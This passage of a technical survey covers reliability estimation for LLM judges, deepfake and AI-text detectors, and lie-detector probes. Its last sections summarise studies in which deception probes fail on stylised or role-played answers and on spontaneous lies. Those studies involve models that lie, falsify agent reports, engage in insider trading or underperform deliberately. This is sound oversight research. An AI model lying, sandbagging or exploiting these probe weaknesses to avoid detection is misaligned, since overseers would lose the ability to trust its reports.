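The sample is also small. For 46 right out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 0.81 to 0.97, and repeating the same 50 comparisons three times doesn't narrow it. With GPT-5.1, the four-point lead over fixed diverse precedents was not statistically significant.

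Wu and colleagues recommend human review for comparisons that are about equally far from easy and hard precedents. But the judge with precedents was right on 92% of the 50 comparisons in this ambiguous zone, about the same as its accuracy in the main test. The warning therefore doesn't seem to pick out this judge's errors, which is understandable because it was built from another judge's errors.

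### Learning which judges to trust

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) present Jury-on-Demand, which replaces the neighbours with a trained predictor of reliability. They use a pool of ten language models to grade summaries and answers to questions. For each judge, they train a set of decision trees to predict whether its grade will be close to a human expert's. The inputs include the text's length, readability, number of difficult words and similarity to topics such as finance, along with ten numbers that summarize its embedding.

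For each new text, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their grades, weighted by that reliability. Suppose it picks three judges with predicted reliabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and their grades are 4, 2 and 5. The weighted average is $(3.6 + 1.4 + 3.0)/2.2 = 3.64$. The plain average is 3.67, so in a case like this, the choice of judges matters more than the weights.

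Li and colleagues report that these juries agreed with human rankings significantly better than single judges or fixed juries. Results were best with about five to eight of the ten judges, so the system seems to work more by leaving out a few unsuitable judges than by finding the one right judge. They tested the juries on texts from the same datasets as the training texts, and compared them with single judges and four kinds of fixed jury. A comparison with a nearest-neighbour version would also be important, because trained routers gained little over nearest-neighbour ones.

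The predicted reliabilities cannot be used directly as probabilities that a grade is right, because each judge has its own tolerance for how far its grade may be from the human grade. Li and colleagues chose these tolerances to make the final ranking as good as possible. A reliability of 0.9 for one judge could refer to being within one grade of the human grade, while 0.6 for another refers to matching it exactly.

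SABRE computes its weights from a whole calibration set instead of the input's neighbours. These weights are less noisy than a record on five or seven examples, but they are the same for every input, so they can't reflect a weakness on one kind of input. The malware scanner that is right on 90% of all files and 48% of packed programs would get the same weight on a packed program as on any other file.

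### Choosing well without knowing how reliable the choice is

We can choose the best classifier as long as we rank the candidates correctly, even if our estimates of their reliability are wrong. For example, if two classifiers have reliabilities of 0.55 and 0.50 on some kind of input, and we estimate them at 0.95 and 0.90, we still pick the better one, but we trust it far too much.

When we pick the classifier with the highest estimate, that estimate also tends to be too high. Suppose ten classifiers are each right on 80% of inputs in some region, and their mistakes are independent. Each has a 21% chance of being right on all seven neighbours, so there is a 90% chance that at least one has a perfect record. A selection rule will then pick a classifier with a local accuracy of 1.00 and a reliability of 0.80. With 100 neighbours, the best of the ten records would still average about 0.86. The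 effect is smaller for real classifiers because they tend to make some of the same mistakes.

Neighbours can still be useful for judging one classifier when they don't help choose among several. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard. One model answers 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones correctly, and another answers 90% and 40%. The first is better on both kinds, so a router gains nothing from knowing which kind a question is. But this knowledge helps a lot in deciding when to trust the first model. Ranking its answers by the kind of question gives an AUROC of 0.80 for separating right answers from wrong ones. The routing plateau is therefore evidence that question embeddings contain little information about the *differences* between models on a given question. Testing how well they predict whether one model will be right requires a separate comparison of that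 model's estimates across questions.

The two tasks also differ when every candidate fails. On the benchmark with nine models, even the oracle scored 83%. When no model can answer a question, the router's choice doesn't affect accuracy, but a reliability estimate should be close to zero.

Someone who selects among classifiers and also needs to know how far to trust the result can treat the whole procedure as one detector. They run it on each anchor in a second set that plays no part in the selection, record whether the final verdict was right, and compute local accuracy from those records. The estimate then applies to the verdict they receive, and the luck that helped one classifier win on the first set of anchors no longer inflates it.

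## Detectors of generated media and of lies: which labelled examples carry over

New image generators and language models keep appearing, so detectors of deepfakes, generated text and lies often receive kinds of input that nobody has labelled yet. The labelled examples used to estimate their reliability can be *source anchors*, which come from the same collections as the training data, or *target anchors*, which come from the setting where the detector is used and are usually fewer. Several studies from 2026 are relevant to this choice, but they tested calibration or the detectors themselves. No published study appears to have used labelled neighbours to estimate whether a particular verdict from such a detector is right, so what follows about neighbours is mostly inference.

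### Calibration on new deepfake generators

In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) took three detectors of manipulated faces, all trained on face swaps, and tested each on images from about 20 generators. The AUROC for telling fake frames from real ones ranged from 0.43 to 0.99.

The main experiment used one of the detectors and 21 generators. Biswas fitted a calibrator, a function that turns the detector's raw score into a probability that the frame is fake, on six generators similar to the training data. He then applied it unchanged to all 21. For comparison, he fitted a separate calibrator for each generator on its own labelled frames. The table shows the calibration error for four generators, including blendface, which is one of the six used to fit the first calibrator.

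| Generator | AUROC | No calibrator | Source calibrator | Target calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blendface | 0.943 | 0.081 | 0.040 | 0.017 |
| ddim | 0.766 | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.018 |
| DiT | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.432 | 0.015 |
| pixart | 0.433 | 0.580 | 0.514 | 0.024 |

The source calibrator's error averaged 0.033 on generators where the AUROC was above 0.85, and 0.451 where it was below 0.60. Across all 21 generators, the correlation between this error and AUROC was −0.98. Target calibrators had errors of at most 0.06 for every detector and generator, and about 100 labelled frames were typically enough to reduce the error to 0.03–0.05.

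The near-perfect correlation between AUROC and calibration error is not very surprising, because the same mistake lowers the first and raises the second. When a fake gets the score of a real frame, the source calibrator maps that score to high confidence that the frame is real. Local accuracy estimated from source anchors would probably fail in the same way if the new fakes lie among real source frames in the embedding.

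An earlier version of the study concluded that even target labels couldn't repair calibration for weak detectors. Biswas traced this to a fault in how the program handled ties. The program sorted the estimates, split them into equal-sized groups, and left ties in their original order, which happened to be sorted by label. Some groups then contained only fakes and others only real frames, so a nearly constant estimate with a true calibration error of 0.008 appeared to have one of 0.268. Ties are also common in local accuracy, so anyone who evaluates it with equal-sized groups should break ties at random.

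Biswas also found that the average entropy of the detector's outputs, which is high when they are close to 50:50, identified the generators with high calibration error (AUROC 0.99). This warning needs no labels, but it applies to a whole batch of frames from one generator and doesn't show which verdicts in the batch are wrong.

### Calibrated but unable to choose

Suppose a deepfake detector gives 1,000 verdicts on images from a new generator, half with high confidence and half with low. Based on the source anchors, we would expect it to be right on 95% of the high-confidence verdicts and 70% of the low-confidence ones. It is actually right on 600 of the 1,000, and the table shows two ways these could be distributed.

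| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 300 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Right, low confidence | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Calibration error with source estimates | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Estimates after target calibration | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.80 and 0.40 |
| Calibration error after target calibration | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC for right against wrong verdicts | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Risk if we accept only the confident half | 40% | 20% |

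Target labels make the estimates correct in both cases. In case A, though, every verdict gets the same estimate, so we know that 40% are wrong but have no idea which. The Brier score separates the two properties. If group $g$ contains a share $n_g$ of the verdicts and has estimate $p_g$ and accuracy $a_g$, and overall accuracy is $a$, then

$$\text{Brier} = a(1-a) - \underbrace{\sum_g n_g (a_g - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_g n_g (p_g - a_g)^2}_{\text{calibration}} .$$

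After target calibration, the calibration term is zero in both cases. Resolution is 0 in case A and 0.04 in case B, so the Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.20. Biswas measured both terms for the probability that a frame is fake. With target labels, the calibration term was at most 0.0054 for every detector and generator, but resolution was low wherever the AUROC was close to 0.5.

A calibrator can't separate two frames with the same score. At most, it can correct a reversed ranking, as it did for a mismatched detector with an AUROC of 0.26. An estimate from neighbours could in principle separate such frames, because it also uses the embedding. But with only 100 target labels, a reasonably precise estimate would need nearly all of them as neighbours, so it would be close to the average accuracy.

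### Grouping texts by length

When we know which property of an input causes errors, we can group the anchors by that property and skip the embedding. For generated text, length is an obvious candidate. Many detectors average a small clue from every token (a word or part of one), so their scores are noisier on short texts. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out the effect on false alarms. If a threshold flags a share $\alpha$ of human texts with $n_0$ tokens, and the average score of human texts doesn't depend on length, then at $n$ tokens it flags

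$$\alpha(n) = 1 - \Phi\big(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{1-\alpha}$ its quantile. A threshold that flags 1% of human texts at 200 tokens would flag 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50.

They then tested three detectors on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, with machine-written texts from two language models. They compared a single threshold, set on 200-token texts, with a separate threshold for each length, set on human texts of that length to give a 5% false-alarm rate.

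| Detector | Tokens | False alarms, single threshold | False alarms, threshold for the length | Machine texts flagged, threshold for the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 10 | 29.4% | 5.0% | 10.5% |
| Binoculars | 50 | 16.7% | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Binoculars | 200 | 6.8% | 5.0% | 59.1% |
| Log-likelihood | 10 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| Log-likelihood | 50 | 3.5% | 5.0% | 9.7% |
| Log-likelihood | 200 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 36.3% |

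The fourth column averages 300 random splits of the data, and the other columns come from one split. The single threshold produced errors in opposite directions for the two detectors, because the log-likelihood scores of human texts fall as the texts get shorter. A correction for one detector therefore can't be reused for another.

Separate thresholds fixed the false alarms, but alarms on short texts remained less reliable. If half of all texts are machine-written, the rates in that split imply that a Binoculars alarm is right 90% of the time at 200 tokens and 64% at 10 tokens. A log-likelihood alarm at 10 tokens is right only 43% of the time. Janga and Zhan therefore withhold all verdicts at lengths where the detector catches too few machine-written texts. If it must catch at least half, only Binoculars at 200 tokens passes.

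*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Kazakh. A public detector flagged 25.5% of human passages and 87.6% of 50-word excerpts. Other detectors, with thresholds set on Kazakh human texts, flagged only 0.6% to 1.4% of new human texts but missed much of the machine text.

Human-written texts from the setting where a detector will be used are sometimes available without any labelling. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on essays from 2022, when the application deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, and assumed that people had written all of them. Both detectors rarely labelled these essays as "AI". Such essays can be used to estimate how often a detector mislabels human writing, but not how often it misses AI writing.

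### Grouping images by quality

Copies of a viral image lose quality as people crop, resize and compress them, and the traces that detectors rely on fade. In *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) make use of this in four steps:

1. Find near-duplicates of the image on the web and run the detector on each copy, which gives a raw score $l$.
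2. Estimate the quality $q$ of each copy with a separate program.
3. Using labelled images, fit one bell curve to the scores of real images and another to those of generated ones, with means $\mu_0(q)$ and $\mu_1(q)$ and spreads $\sigma_0(q)$ and $\sigma_1(q)$ that depend on quality. Replace each score with

$$\hat l = \frac{(l-\mu_0(q))^2}{2\sigma_0(q)^2} - \frac{(l-\mu_1(q))^2}{2\sigma_1(q)^2} + \ln\frac{\sigma_0(q)}{\sigma_1(q)} .$$

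4. Add up the new scores and call the image generated if the sum is positive.

For example, suppose the two means are −2 and 2 at high quality but −0.3 and 0.3 at low quality, and both spreads are always 1. A raw score of 1 then becomes 4.0 for a high-quality copy, which means odds of about 55 to 1 that the image is generated. For a low-quality copy it becomes 0.6, which means odds of less than 2 to 1.

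Guillaro and colleagues tested this with six detectors on two collections. One has 1,100 images, each with 124 copies that they degraded in the lab, and they used about half of it to fit the curves. The other has 9,646 real copies of 162 viral images. The figures are the average of the accuracy on real images and on generated ones.

| Method | Lab copies | Web copies |
|---|---|---|
| One random copy | 70.7% | 63.4% |
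| Plain average of all copies | 73.2% | 63.0% |
| Average of the ten best copies by quality | 77.6% | 66.0% |
| Earliest copy | – | 67.3% |
| Quality-aware, fitted on lab copies | 81.6% | 70.3% |
| Quality-aware, fitted on web copies | – | 71.4% |

Pooling copies helped little on the web until the scores were adjusted for quality. The curves fitted on lab copies carried over rather well, since fitting them on web copies instead added only 1.1 points. With 162 images, that difference could easily be chance, and the change for individual detectors ranged from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 6.0. The lab curves probably carried over because Guillaro and colleagues designed the lab copies to match the cropping and compression they saw on the web.

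Nobody knows the correct label of the near-duplicates, so they can't serve as anchors. They let the detector score the same image several times, but adding up those scores overstates the evidence because it treats the copies as independent. Ten copies with odds of 2 to 1 each would give combined odds of about 1,000 to 1, even though all ten may mislead the detector in the same way.

### One attribute or many neighbours

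Grouping labelled examples by one attribute is enough when we can measure that attribute on every new input and the detector's accuracy varies little within each group. Text length fails the second condition. With the log-likelihood detector at 50 tokens, Janga and Zhan's threshold gave a false-alarm rate of 5% on the mixture of texts, but 13.2% on the encyclopedia texts and 0.8% on the news texts.

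The natural fix is to group by kind of text as well, but the number of groups grows quickly. Six lengths and three kinds of text make 18 groups, which need 1,800 labels at 100 per group. Neighbours could help when several attributes matter at once, or when nobody knows which ones do. But finding useful neighbours requires an embedding that captures those attributes, and one that mainly represents meaning may ignore length or compression. A sensible compromise would be to look for neighbours only among anchors of similar length or quality. Janga and Zhan suggest a simple related method that sets the threshold from the human texts closest in length to the new one. They have not tested it, and their guarantee for fixed groups doesn't cover it.

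### Neighbours that replace the verdict

The experiment closest to neighbour-based reliability estimation is on fake speech. In *Can External Sources Help the Knowledge Cut-off Issues in Audio Deepfake Detection?*, Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2025) took a detector trained on about 74,000 hours of audio and built a database of labelled social media clips that were not in its training data. For each clip, the database stores the detector's embedding and score, along with the correct label. The method classifies a new clip using its nearest neighbours in the database and leaves the detector unchanged.

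The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common.

| Method | 4-second clips | 50-second clips |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 27.2% | 14.9% |
| Average detector score of the neighbours | 27.2% | 14.9% |
| Vote of the five nearest labels | 15.1% | 12.2% |
| The same vote, neighbours chosen by voice | 25.7% | 21.5% |
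| Detector after further training on the database | 12.2% | 9.0% |

The improvement came from the labels, since averaging the detector's scores over similar clips didn't help (second row). The embedding evidently contained information about the new fakes that the detector's final step didn't use. Neighbours with similar voices (in age, gender, emotion and voice quality) were much less useful, presumably because a real and a fake clip can share all of these traits.

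Retraining on the same clips worked even better, but adding a clip to a database takes much less computation. Wang and colleagues also found that the benefit was limited when the test clips came from a very different source than the database, which is another reason to use target anchors.

The method uses these neighbours to replace the detector's verdict, not to assess it. The database already stores scores and correct labels, so the detector's local accuracy could be computed without collecting new data. None of the decision rules compared does this, though the strong result for label agreement gives some reason to expect that it would work.

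Two detectors of generated images also use retrieval to reach a verdict. *Beyond Known Fakes* (2025) classifies images by their distance to reference images. Outliers in the reference set made the results unreliable with a single neighbour, but 10 to 50 neighbours worked about equally well. *VRAG-DFD* (2026) gives a multimodal language model five retrieved pieces of reference information. One of its prompts contains the correct label and an instruction to write reasoning that discards opposing references as noise. A reliability estimate would instead need to treat neighbours that contradict the verdict as a reason to doubt it.

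### Lie detectors and misleading similarity

Many lie detectors for language models are *probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. Their performance can change drastically when the lies have a different style or come from a different setting.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on answers from models told to be honest or to lie. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 on similar answers. When the largest model answered in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate or an academic, the average AUROC fell to 0.485. Adding examples in four of the styles to the training data gave an AUROC of 0.983 on the other four. But this experiment used a different layer of the network, where a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged about 0.92. Most of the recovery therefore seems to come from the choice of layer,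 which would matter just as much for finding the labelled examples most similar to a new input.

Role-play causes similar failures. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had language models answer factual questions as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They placed true and false answers after the same description of the character, so that the description couldn't reveal the label. The AUROC of one earlier probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33. Further tests suggested that many probes respond to whether an answer follows instructions or is likely in its context. Both usually coincide with truth in the training data, but not during role-play. A probe trained on examples without this correlation scored 0.98.

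Suppose a model playing an ancient astronomer is asked whether the Earth goes round the Sun, and ten anchors deal with the same question. In eight, the model answered as itself, and the probe was right every time. In the other two, it played a character, and the probe was wrong both times. Local accuracy is 0.80, but the estimate for the new answer should probably be far lower, because only the two anchors in which the model played a character share the feature that makes the probe fail. The anchors should therefore record the context of each answer, including any character or instructions, and the search should compare contexts as well as topics.

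The labels also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its default role, even when the character it is playing would believe the answer. Anchors labelled by the character's beliefs would give these cases the opposite label.

Changing the embedding may help labelled examples carry over. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on reports by a model that had engaged in insider trading, on its replies to a follow-up question, and on deliberate underperformance. The AUROC was 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606, respectively. Training on labelled examples from each test set raised it to 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. A probe trained only on the role-play data nearly matched these scores for the reports and for underperformance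 when it used 14 or 15 selected directions of the embedding, but selecting them required labels from the target data. When a language model instead chose directions by their apparent meaning, without such labels, the probe achieved most of this improvement for the reports (0.881) but not for underperformance (0.662).

So the embedding did contain the features the probe needed, mixed with others specific to the role-play scenarios. Distances in the full embedding depend on all of these features, which may be why examples on similar topics could dominate the nearest neighbours. Measuring distance only along the directions that transfer might find better anchors, but Yoo and Skapars tested probes rather than nearest neighbours.

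Labelled examples from one language model probably can't be used to estimate whether a detector is right about another. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained every trainable detector separately for each model. The activations of two models aren't directly comparable, and a probe's mistakes on one model may not recur on another.

### Too few verified lies

Labelled examples from the target setting are hard to collect for lies, because someone has to establish that the model had the correct information when it gave a false answer. Instructing a model to lie produces plenty of examples, but these may not carry over to spontaneous lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for detectors on two models. Only 9% and 4% of the deceptive test answers were spontaneous, and the detectors could barely recognise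 them, though they separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly. A probe may even detect the instruction instead of the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that probes could tell honest from deceptive instructions even when the response stated no answer.

A probe can learn from few examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with one to ten examples of dishonesty. Using 340 honest examples instead of an equally small number raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.055. In a separate test on spam emails, adding artificial examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, apparently because the probes learned the style of the model that wrote the artificial examples. Ten artificial anchors that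 are variations on one lie would also look like ten neighbours but contain little more information than one.

A detector can rank examples well and still miss many cases when its threshold allows few false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It found 57% of the cases when the threshold allowed 2% false alarms on neutral turns, but only 19% when it allowed 1%.

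Honest answers from the setting where a lie detector will be used are much easier to collect than verified lies, and they can show where the detector raises false alarms. Estimating how often it misses a particular kind of lie requires verified lies of that kind. If only three have been verified and the detector caught all three, the Wilson interval for its success rate on that kind of lie still runs from 0.44 to 1.
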